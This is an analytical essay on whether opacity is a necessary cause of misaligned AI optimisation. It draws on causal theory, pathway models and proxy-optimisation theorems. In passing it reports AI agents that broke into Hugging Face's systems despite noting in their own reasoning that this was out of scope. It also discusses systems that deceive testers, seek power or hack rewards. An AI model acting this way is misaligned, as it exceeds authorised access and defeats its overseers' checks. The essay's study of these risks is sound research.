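# Is opacity a necessary precursor of misaligned optimisation by AI systems?

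## The claim that AI danger starts with systems nobody understands

An AI system is opaque when people cannot tell how it works, what it is directed at, or what effects it will have. In one familiar account of how AI could end in catastrophe, people first stop understanding the systems they build, the systems then optimise for the wrong thing, and people finally lose control of them. An account like this, in which each stage leads to the next, is a staged pathway model.

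If an AI system can optimise for the wrong thing only when nobody understands it, then making systems understandable would prevent the problem, and that work should come before other safeguards. If well-understood systems can also optimise for the wrong thing, understanding them is one precaution among several.

### Training a neural network

The worry comes from how developers build modern AI. In ordinary software, a person writes the instructions. In deep learning, the method behind the leading systems, the system instead learns from examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains. A neural network is in effect a very large arithmetical formula. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or a coded piece of text, passes them through layers of simple units and outputs numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by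 adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products and passes on the result after a small fixed transformation. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first.

Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times. The network processes an example. A formula that the developers chose, the loss function, measures how far the output lies from the wanted one. An algorithm works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and shifts the weight a little in the helpful direction:

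$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Makers of language models first run this procedure on huge amounts of text, with the next word as the right answer. They then train the model further with rewards, often based on the judgements of people who compare its replies. The procedure does not record what any weight is for.

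Programmers do not write a language model's behaviour into its code, as they do with ordinary software. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that in. Researchers first hoped that each unit in a network would represent one idea, and a few did. Most turned out to help represent many unrelated ideas, because a network can hold more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them, which is called superposition. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million recognisable concepts in one mid-sized commercial model, and he suspects that even a small model may hold a billion or more.

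Opacity is separate from secrecy, though companies do withhold a good deal about their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, look at every number in it, and still have no idea why it produces one word rather than another.

This is why Amodei, quoting his colleague Chris Olah, says that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the network's general layout, the data and the training algorithm, and a mechanism emerges that nobody designed, much as a gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but not the plant's exact shape. This need not be alarming in itself, since Amodei's list of things that people understand in principle but not in detail also includes harmless things such as snowflakes.

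### What counts as misaligned optimisation

A system optimises when it selects actions by how well they score on some target. The optimisation is misaligned when pursuing that target departs from what the designers, or the people affected, want. This concern is older than modern neural networks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. That purpose is often a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what they want. For example, a news site that wants satisfied readers may have its software maximise clicks.

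A misaligned optimiser succeeds at something it should not be doing, so the definition excludes plain incompetence, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong. Usage in the field is looser. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find researchers using "alignment" to refer to performing tasks reliably, avoiding harmful social trends, and preventing a takeover by AI systems. They point out that a recommender system can maximise clicks exactly as its designers wish and still be called misaligned because it damages social cohesion or truthfulness. Counting the people affected as well as the designers brings such a recommender within the definition.

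Legibility, the opposite of opacity, is the degree to which people can read a system's mechanism, goal or reasoning well enough to predict and correct it. Interpretability research tries to make the inside of trained networks legible. A system can be legible in one respect but not in another. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes the written reasoning of one agent: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". The agent carried on, noting that its peers were doing the same. A person with the log could read that reasoning, but nobody could have read it off the weights that produced it.

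### How strong the claim is

Amodei's essay contains the clearest strong version of the claim. He describes many of the risks of generative AI as "ultimately consequences of this opacity", and adds that people could deal with them far more easily if they understood how the models work inside. The first claim is about what causes the risks, and the second is about how hard they are to address. The second could be true even if the first is false, because opacity can make a problem harder to fix without having caused it.

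In some of Amodei's examples, opacity is the whole problem. Where the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, they cannot use a model that nobody can explain. Misalignment is harder to fit to this causal reading. Amodei argues that people who do not understand a system's mechanism cannot predict harmful actions its makers did not intend, and therefore "struggle to rule them out". In that argument, opacity keeps people from finding out whether a system has a harmful tendency, rather than causing the tendency.

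Amodei says the training process makes it possible for AI systems to develop tendencies towards deception and power-seeking without anyone having put them in, and that the same unplanned growth makes these tendencies difficult to detect. On that description, opacity and misalignment have a common cause and would occur together even if neither produced the other. Opacity could still do a lot of damage by letting a bad tendency survive checks that would otherwise have caught it, and perhaps that is all Amodei means by "consequences". This weaker claim is enough to support his practical conclusion that companies and governments should speed up interpretability research.

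Few authors treat opacity as strictly necessary, and several staged accounts begin elsewhere. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, start with a misspecified reward, one that fails to match the designer's preferences, and a system's growing knowledge of its own situation. In the next stages, the system exploits flaws in the reward, develops misaligned goals that carry over beyond training, and pursues power. They label the arrows between these steps "contributing factors". They cite the black-box nature of networks as the reason nobody can formally verify their behaviour. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) starts with optimisation pressure, which drives a model's effective objective away from what its developer intended. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the first hazard on the path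 to a sudden loss of control is superintelligent capability.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, went through the threat models in the literature and drew out eight properties that those models treat as necessary for loss of control:

- agency
- autonomous replication
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on a correct reward learns a different goal
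- persuasion
- reward hacking, which is scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose
- self-preservation
- situational awareness
- strategic deception

The list omits opacity, but this shows little, because the list covers only properties of AI systems, and opacity is a relation between a system and the people trying to understand it. Opacity does appear late in the sequence. Uuk and colleagues say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system, so a failure of prediction can amount to loss of control by definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also places opacity late. In its "passive" scenarios, people hand over important decisions to systems whose workings are "too opaque, complex, or fast" for meaningful oversight, so opacity is one of three possible reasons that oversight fails.

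The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, makes an argument that better supports the first link. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that training acts on behaviour, because behaviour is what a loss function can measure, but that many different inner goals would produce the same good behaviour on the training examples. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, a MIRI report, therefore call behavioural training an "incredibly imprecise way to specify goals". MIRI expects networks to end up with unpredictable stand-ins for the objective their developers trained them on, and it compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, but humans ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a fair guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Developers also cannot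 check which stand-in a network has. According to MIRI, modern AI development has no methods for getting particular inner properties into a system "or for verifying that they're there".

This argument combines two problems, that developers cannot choose a system's goal and that they cannot see it, but only the second is opacity. Developers who could see everything inside a system but could not choose its goal would know that the goal was wrong. They could then refuse to release the system, which would be a major benefit, but the wrong goal would still have arisen. MIRI seems to accept this. It says that even with effective interpretability tools, the prospects for making a superintelligent system robustly safe "would be grim", because the same machinery makes the system both dangerous and effective. MIRI also recognises a failure that involves no hidden goal, in which the system pursues exactly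 the objective developers specified and everything they left out suffers. It considers this failure less pressing only because developers cannot yet instil any precise objective.

Other strong claims for interpretability also concern checking a system, and they could be true even if opacity had never caused a misaligned goal. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) holds that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", and *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) calls the study of internal mechanisms essential for building "auditable, verifiable AI systems". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that good behaviour proves little, because a misaligned system might behave well in order to pass its tests, and that interpretability is still very far from giving the confidence that a check would need.

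### Mechanism, goal and consequences

Part of the trouble is that "nobody understands it" runs together three kinds of ignorance. A route planner is enough to separate them.

Suppose a town council commissions a route planner and tells the programmer only to minimise distance. The programmer stores the length of every road and uses a standard search, which extends the shortest known routes outwards from the starting point until one reaches the destination. A patient student could follow each step on paper, and the goal is stated in the code. Yet the planner sends lorries down a lane past a school because the lane is forty metres shorter than the main road. Nobody at the council had thought of that. This is opacity of consequences, where people know the target and the mechanism but cannot foresee what pursuing the target will do in the world.

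Suppose the council replaces the search with a neural network trained to give the same routes. The network has opacity of mechanism, which means that people cannot tell how a system computes its outputs, even with full access to its code and parameters. The council can still check the network's goal by using the old program. A town with 2,000 junctions has just under four million pairs of start and destination, and a computer can compare the network's answer with the true shortest route for every pair. If they all match, the network minimises distance on this map. The council also knows the consequences, because it has been watching the same traffic for years.

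Opacity of goal means that people cannot tell what target a system's behaviour is directed at. Separating it from other kinds of opacity takes a more contrived example. Suppose the council has inherited a printed table from a former contractor that gives the turn to take at each junction for each destination, with no note of how he compiled it. The mechanism is plain, and traffic counts show where everyone goes. But every road in town has the same speed limit, so the shortest route is also the quickest, and nobody can tell which of the two the table is meant to give. When a longer but faster bypass opens, the staff need to know which it is so that they can extend the table.

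In trained networks, these kinds of opacity usually occur together. People who cannot read the mechanism usually cannot read the goal from it either, and the exhaustive check that works for a town map is not feasible for a system that accepts any question as input. Even so, evidence about one kind of opacity may settle nothing about another. The lorries outside the school are a counterexample to the claim that misaligned optimisation needs an opaque mechanism or an opaque goal, but not to the claim that it needs unforeseen consequences. The remedies also differ, because a tool that showed every step of the planner's arithmetic would not have helped the council foresee the problem at the school.

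If opacity of consequences includes every failure to foresee something, the claim that misaligned optimisation requires opacity becomes nearly true by definition. Designers seldom set out to do harm, so most bad outcomes involve something that somebody failed to foresee. Großmann makes a similar complaint about the word "misalignment". Unless people fix the relevant intention in advance, they can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended, and misalignment becomes a "catch-all explanation for failure". He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, its action might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers caused serious harm decades later, the same action would count as misaligned under a purely retrospective test.

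His remedy comes from negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Applied to opacity, the test is what people could learn about the mechanism and the goal beforehand, and what a competent person could have predicted from that. The outcome with the lorries was foreseeable, since anyone could have traced the shortest routes on a map. Großmann, by contrast, describes an AI system that helps a drug company to optimise a protein interaction. If a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction emerges only later, nobody could have predicted it by studying the system.

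The claim is nearly true, but people sometimes foresee a harm and go ahead anyway. If a council learns that its route planner sends traffic past a school, and keeps using it because drivers like short routes, the system is misaligned even though nothing about it is opaque.

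## What it would take for opacity to be a necessary cause

The council that knowingly keeps a harmful route planner is a single counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that misaligned optimisation always needs opacity, but not the weaker claim that opacity is a cause of most misalignment, or of the worst of it. Philosophers and epidemiologists have ways of distinguishing such claims, and these apply to AI with little change.

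### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A necessary cause is one that the effect cannot occur without, as ordinary fires cannot occur without oxygen. A sufficient cause guarantees its effect. A contributing cause makes the effect more likely. Smoking, for example, is a contributing cause of lung cancer, although some smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do.

Opacity is not sufficient for misaligned optimisation, because some opaque systems optimise for the right thing, such as a neural network that gives the shortest route for every journey in town. If opacity were necessary, no legible system would optimise for the wrong thing, so one clear case of a legible system doing so would refute the claim. Examples of misaligned opaque systems cannot establish necessity, however many there are, because some opaque systems would go wrong even if their opacity played no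 part. Opacity is a contributing cause if the same systems would go wrong less often once people could read them, which can only be shown by comparing how often they go wrong with and without opacity.

Much of what people call a cause is neither necessary nor sufficient. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Nor was it sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, $A$ is an INUS condition of a result if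 the result occurs exactly when

$$(A \land X) \lor Y$$

is true, and neither $A$ nor $X$ is enough alone. Here $X$ is the rest of the set that contains $A$, and $Y$ covers all the other ways to get the result.

Let $A$ be opacity. Then $X$ might consist of a training method that rewards only behaviour, a set of examples consistent with several goals, and a later situation in which those goals lead to different actions. $Y$ would include a news site that knowingly maximises clicks. Mackie allows that the same factor may appear in every alternative, which would make it necessary. A defender of the strong claim therefore has to show that opacity also appears in every alternative in $Y$.

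To blame opacity for a particular incident, Mackie's analysis also requires that the rest of $X$ was present and that no route lacking $A$ was. An investigator who finds a hidden goal in an AI system still has to check whether a badly chosen reward would have produced the same behaviour. However, a factor can be necessary even when neither of the two events it caused was necessary. In Mackie's example, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, gets injured. He misses his innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either would have lost the match, so neither was necessary, but the injury was, because it caused both. Opacity could likewise be necessary for an AI incident if it let a wrong goal through testing and also kept the operators from noticing a flawed reward.

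Mackie also points out that a causal question is incomplete until we specify which cases to compare. "What causes influenza?" may mean "What separates people who catch it from everyone else?" or "Why do only some people catch it when the virus is around?" He calls the set of cases the causal field. If the field is today's large neural networks, opacity cannot distinguish the misaligned ones from the rest, because all are largely opaque. It can make a difference only in a wider field that includes systems people can read, or the same networks once people have better tools for reading them. People probably disagree about opacity partly because they have different fields in mind.

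### The component-cause model

Epidemiologists use a similar model, which Kenneth Rothman published in 1976. VanderWeele (2017), in *The Continuing Need for the Sufficient Cause Model Today*, relates it to comparable ideas in other fields. Alrawahi (2017) defines a sufficient cause in this model as a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the outcome, where "minimal" means that nothing in the set is superfluous. The usual diagram shows each set as a pie and each component as a slice. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, draw three pies for one disease and explain that a component may appear in one, two or all three.

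A necessary cause is a slice in every pie. In an example from the textbook chapter *Sufficient and Component Cause Diagrams*, every pie for cervical cancer contains the human papillomavirus, but only some contain smoking. The strong claim about AI is that opacity is like the virus, present in every pie for misaligned optimisation. In the simplified pies that follow, opacity is more like smoking.

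| Route to a misaligned system in use | Components | Is opacity one of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden learned goal | Training rewards behaviour; several goals fit the examples; the system meets a situation where they diverge; nobody can read which goal it has | Yes |
| Known proxy | The target only partly matches what people want; the system optimises it hard; the operators accept the result | No |
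| Competition | Rivals gain by scoring well on a measure that ignores some harm; whoever holds back loses ground; no rule binds them all | No |

Opacity belongs in the first row only because the outcome is a misaligned system in use, not just a wrong goal formed in training. The table is based on the assumption that developers who could read the goal would correct it or withhold the system, which favours the claim that opacity matters.

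When several factors jointly cause an outcome, removing any one of them prevents every case that depends on the combination, so a factor can be well worth removing without being a necessary cause. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give a hypothetical example in which smoking and a second factor jointly cause 21 of 35 cases of a disease. Removing either factor would prevent all 21, and removing smoking would also prevent any cases it causes without the second factor. Similarly, evidence that legibility would have prevented most failures of some kind would not show that opacity was their main cause, because a better training method might have prevented the same failures.

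### Arising, going unnoticed and becoming catastrophic

Whether opacity is necessary also depends on which effect is meant. Misalignment arising, going unnoticed and becoming catastrophic are different effects, each with its own set of sufficient causes.

The claim that opacity is necessary is weakest when it is about how misalignment arises. Its defenders have to show that the known-proxy and competition routes never lead to misalignment, or that they also involve opacity. If "arises" means "arises during training", even the hidden-goal route does not need opacity, because being unable to read a system's goal does not cause the system to acquire it.

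Opacity is much more plausibly necessary for misalignment to go unnoticed than for it to arise. When a system behaves well in every test and nobody can read its goal, people have little other evidence of whether it is misaligned. But they can also miss a problem that was open to view, as the council did with the lorries, because people don't always read what they are able to read.

A catastrophe also requires that the system be able to do enormous damage and that every attempt to stop it fail or come too late. Uuk and colleagues note that a misaligned system might still be controllable if the safety measures around it are good enough. Conversely, people who clearly see a danger may leave the system running because they profit from it. Opacity probably contributes to catastrophe mainly by delaying discovery, which gives a problem time to grow while the system gains users and access. Opacity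 could therefore be very important in practice without being necessary.

### How much of the risk depends on opacity

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, defined two probabilities that quantify these ideas. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a case where the factor and the effect both occurred, the effect would not have occurred without the factor. Courts use the same idea when they decide whether an injury would have happened without somebody's negligence. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in a case where neither the factor nor the effect occurred, adding the factor would have produced the effect.

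For a given AI system, let $O=1$ if it is opaque and $M=1$ if it is misaligned. Write $M_1$ for whether it would be misaligned if it were opaque and $M_0$ for whether it would be misaligned if it were legible. Then

$$\mathrm{PN}=P(M_0=0\mid O=1,\,M=1)$$

$$\mathrm{PS}=P(M_1=1\mid O=0,\,M=0)$$

Nobody can observe the same system as both opaque and legible in otherwise identical circumstances, so counting failures does not directly give these quantities. Under two assumptions, however, they can be calculated from the failure rates of opaque and legible systems.

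One assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that opaque and legible systems do not differ in some other way that affects misalignment. Developers in a hurry might skip interpretability work and choose their rewards carelessly. Opaque systems would then be misaligned more often because of the developers' haste, even if opacity had no effect. Causation may also run the other way, since optimisation can itself make a system harder to interpret.

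The other assumption is that the effect is monotonic, meaning that making a system legible never turns an aligned system into a misaligned one. This is plausible but not certain. For example, if a search engine publishes its ranking formula, spammers can tailor pages to it, and the engine may promote worse pages than before.

Let $p_1$ be the share of opaque systems that are misaligned and $p_0$ the share of legible ones. If both assumptions hold, a fraction $p_0$ of systems would be misaligned either way, a fraction $p_1-p_0$ would be misaligned only if opaque, and the rest would be aligned either way. It follows that

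$$\mathrm{PN}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad \mathrm{PS}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

The three routes in the table of pies make a convenient example. Suppose that a hidden learned goal makes an opaque system misaligned with probability 0.10, a known proxy does so with probability 0.10, and competition with probability 0.05. Suppose also that the routes operate independently. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A system escapes misalignment only if it escapes all three routes, so the total risk is

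$$p_1 = 1-(0.90\times0.90\times0.95)=0.2305.$$

Now suppose that legibility is perfect and removes the hidden-goal route completely, but leaves the other two as they were. The remaining risk is

$$p_0 = 1-(0.90\times0.95)=0.145.$$

Among 10,000 systems, the results would be as follows.

| | If all are opaque | If all are legible |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned through a hidden goal alone | 855 | 0 |
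| Misaligned through a known proxy or competition | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Aligned | 7,695 | 8,550 |

The probability of necessity is $0.0855/0.2305$, or about 0.37. If an opaque system is misaligned, there is a 37% chance that legibility would have prevented the misalignment. The probability of sufficiency is $0.0855/0.855$, or 0.10, so one in ten aligned, legible systems would have been misaligned if they had been opaque. Of the opaque systems, 1,000 have hidden goals, but legibility would prevent misalignment in only 855 of these, because the other 145 would have become misaligned by another route anyway.

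The strong claim is that the probability of necessity equals 1. In this example, that would require both other routes to have a probability of exactly zero. Raising the probability of hidden goals from 0.10 to 0.50 would not be enough, because the probability of necessity would still be only about 0.75. If the other two routes were rare, at 0.01 each, and hidden goals stayed at 0.10, it would be about 0.83. A person could then reasonably say that opacity caused most misalignment while agreeing that it was not strictly necessary.

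Monotonicity holds here by construction, because legibility only removes a route to failure. Researchers studying real systems might not be able to assume it. If they saw failure rates of 23.05% for opaque systems and 14.5% for legible ones, they would then know only that the probability of necessity lay somewhere between 0.37 and 1. At the upper extreme, legibility would prevent all 2,305 of the failures that occur under opacity, but would cause failures in 1,450 other systems.

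### Chains and parallel routes

Safety engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out which combinations of events can lead to an accident. The accident goes at the top, with its possible causes underneath. Causes joined by an AND gate produce the event above them only if all of them occur, while any one cause under an OR gate is enough.

A staged account of catastrophe in which every stage is necessary is one large AND gate. If people fail to understand a system, the system optimises for the wrong thing and nobody stops it, disaster follows, and preventing any one of these prevents the disaster. Someone who pictures the danger this way will naturally want to break the chain at its first link. The picture changes once the middle stage has several causes of its own:

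```
Misaligned optimisation continues uncorrected
└── AND
    ├── A misaligned system is in use
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── hidden learned goal           [opacity]
    │       ├── known proxy
    │       └── competition
    └── Nobody corrects it
        └── OR
            ├── people cannot see the problem [opacity]
            └── people see it but do not act
```

The top event needs one item from each OR gate, which gives six combinations. Opacity appears in four of them. The other two are a proxy that people see and tolerate, and a competitive race that people see and do not stop. Perfect legibility would leave both in place. But it would do more than the three-route calculation suggests, because it would also expose bad proxies that people would want to fix. How much this helps depends on how often people act on what they see, which the diagram does not show.

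### Opacity in published pathway models

Several researchers have drawn or described pathways of this kind for AI. Their models are expert judgements about what could happen and contain no data on how often it does, but they show where in the pathways the researchers place opacity.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats capabilities, not opacity, as the starting hazard for both gradual and sudden loss of control. In the gradual case, systems with general abilities displace human labour, and people who can no longer earn a living lose their autonomy. This doesn't require a hidden goal, since each system could be doing exactly the work its owner wants. But the paper is weaker evidence against opacity being necessary than it looks. It chooses capabilities as the hazard partly because AI developers already test for them, and it describes the distinction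 between a hazard and other sources of risk as somewhat subjective. It does discuss hidden activity in a sudden takeover, where a lack of detectable signs would make prevention harder, but there the hidden activity worsens a danger that has already begun.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the idea of necessary stages. They describe a series of failures in technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and finally recovery, but they say that the series illustrates protective barriers and that some pathways may bypass individual ones. For example, evaluators may understand a system well enough to identify a danger correctly, and governance may still fail to prevent its deployment. They also warn that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that a claim about overall risk must account for alternative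 routes. They list understanding what AI systems do as one of five parts of society's capacity for control, alongside evaluating, monitoring, constraining and interrupting it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers the best support for giving opacity a central place. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety-critical industries that treats an accident as a failure of control. In its basic model, a human controller sends commands to a system that contains an AI and receives information back through sensors. The controller decides what to do using a "process model", which for a human means beliefs about how the system works.

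Many of the failures that Barrett and colleagues list begin with a false belief. The controller may think the AI's reward captures the intended goal when it captures a slightly different one and the tests cannot distinguish the two. The controller may also trust an AI that behaves well only during tests, or underestimate an AI's abilities and rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system. These cases favour a broad reading of opacity, on which a system is opaque whenever the people in charge are wrong about it in some way that matters. The council's route planner would then count as opaque, even though anyone could read its code.

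The broad reading makes opacity far more common, but it also weakens the case for interpretability research, since many false beliefs have other remedies. The council, for example, could have corrected its belief by checking a map. Even on this reading, opacity is not necessary, because Barrett and colleagues also describe two failures that require no false belief. In one, controllers recognise that they should take a system offline but refuse because their organisation depends on it. In the other, the system acts faster than controllers can intervene. Barrett and colleagues' analysis mainly concerns how misalignment goes unnoticed or uncorrected, and leaves aside how an AI becomes misaligned.

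Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, comes closest to a true chain. He argues for catastrophe by 2070 in six steps and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
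- Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do very great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the six premises' probabilities is about 5%, although in 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Opacity does not appear in any of the six premises, but it is one of the reasons for believing the third, along with the possibility that systems deceive their testers and the fact that mistakes may be too harmful to learn from. If legibility halved the probability of that premise and changed nothing else, the product would also halve, to about 2.6%. Opacity would be necessary within this argument only if legibility reduced the probability of some premise to zero.

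Carlsmith gives two reasons to doubt that opacity could be a necessary cause. He writes that mechanistic understanding "isn't the fundamental issue", because people might know how a system works and still be unable to predict an agent much cleverer than they are. In the terms used here, opacity of consequences can remain without opacity of mechanism. He also expects that some developers may knowingly deploy systems that are misaligned, or might be, because of competition and because much of the harm would fall on other people. He calls his estimate a lower bound because his six premises do not cover every route to harm. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive to do so.

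## Mathematical results on optimising a known but imperfect target

Optimising a known proxy is the easiest route to misalignment to study mathematically. A mathematician can write one formula for what people value and another for the target, and define the optimiser as anything that reliably finds high scores on the target. Everyone in such a model can read the goal, and the mechanism can be as simple as a search through a list, so opacity in either cannot explain any resulting harm.

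Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that judges its research by counting publications. At first the count and the quality of the research rise together. But the staff have limited time, so they begin to neglect significance and originality, which the count doesn't measure, and publish many variations of the same paper. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb and doesn't specify when the damage starts or how bad it gets.

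### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who wants more of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world bit by bit until the proxy can go no higher.

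Suppose, for example, that the true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of two goods and their total cannot exceed 10. The square roots mean that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The proxy is $\sqrt{a}$, which leaves out $b$. The world starts with two units of each good, so up to six more units can be added.

| $a$ | $b$ | Unspent | Proxy $\sqrt{a}$ | True value |
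|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Until it reaches (8, 2), the machine uses only idle resources and true value rises by half, so anyone judging the proxy by these early results would think it excellent. After that, every further unit of $a$ comes out of $b$. At (8, 2) a little more $b$ is worth twice as much as a little more $a$, so the exchange leaves people worse off, but the machine continues because $b$ does not appear in its target. The best possible outcome for people was (5, 5), with a value of 4.47.

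Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If some $b$ remained at the end, the machine could remove a little of it, spend the freed resources on $a$ and raise its score, so it would not yet have reached the maximum.

They describe the machine as a "black box" about which the person knows only that it raises the proxy. Assuming so little about the machine makes the result more general. The proof doesn't require an opaque mechanism, since it covers every optimiser that reaches the maximum, including one whose every step people can follow.

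The loss in the example is modest because $b$ cannot fall below zero, and people still end up better off, at 3.16 compared with 2.83 at the start. The main theorem concerns cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It assumes compactness, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes true value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

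Neth gives an example that meets the condition. True value is $x+y$, the proxy is $x$, and the limit on resources is $2^x+2^y\le 20$. However far the machine lowers $y$, it cannot raise $x$ above $\log_2 20$, or about 4.32. If $y$ cannot go below 0, the final true value is about 4.25. It would be about −5.7 with a floor of −10, and about −95.7 with a floor of −100.

To Neth, this makes the theorem weaker than it sounds, since the minimum levels of real attributes may be comfortable. Compactness also rules out any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get, although people can clearly do damage in such a world too. Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Under this condition, optimising the proxy fully always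 leaves people worse off than they began. The square-root example fails the condition if it starts at (2, 2) but meets it if it starts at (3, 3), where the initial value is 3.46. I find this version more convincing than the original because it doesn't need infinitely bad outcomes, only that people already have a fair amount of something the target ignores.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They include only revenue and engagement in the target, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard. In the simulation, optimising any two of the four attributes eventually led to a net loss. The simulation adds the four attributes with equal weight and uses a simple formula for limited attention,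 so it illustrates the theorem but does not show what any real platform does. The review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) lists concerns that include how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

### Why nearly every proxy can mislead

Omission is only one way to get a target wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when any proxy at all would be safe to optimise. They work with policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and with two reward functions, the true one and the proxy. Each reward function gives every policy an expected score, $J$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

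$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy score but worsen performance on the true objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A target that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores better by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms. A target that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, because none of the eight possible combinations of clean rooms has a higher target score but a lower value to the owner than another.

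That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads, while another always cleans the kitchen. The coin-tosser averages 0.5 on the target and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while the kitchen robot scores 0 on the target and is worth 1 to the owner. The coin-tosser therefore scores higher on the target even though it is worth less to the owner.

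The same argument works against almost any proxy. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable and that neither reward function is constant. Take a policy that is best on both reward functions and one that is worst on both, and mix them by following the best with some probability and the worst otherwise. On each reward function, any other policy scores the same as one of these mixtures. Suppose a policy matches the 60% mixture on the true reward but the 40% mixture on the proxy. It then does better than the 50% mixture on the true reward and worse on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, which means that both reward functions rank all policies identically.

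When all stochastic policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same score or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. A proxy that ranks policies perfectly is not an imperfect target, so the only unhackable imperfect proxies are those that give every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues call such constant rewards trivial, and they give the machine nothing to optimise.

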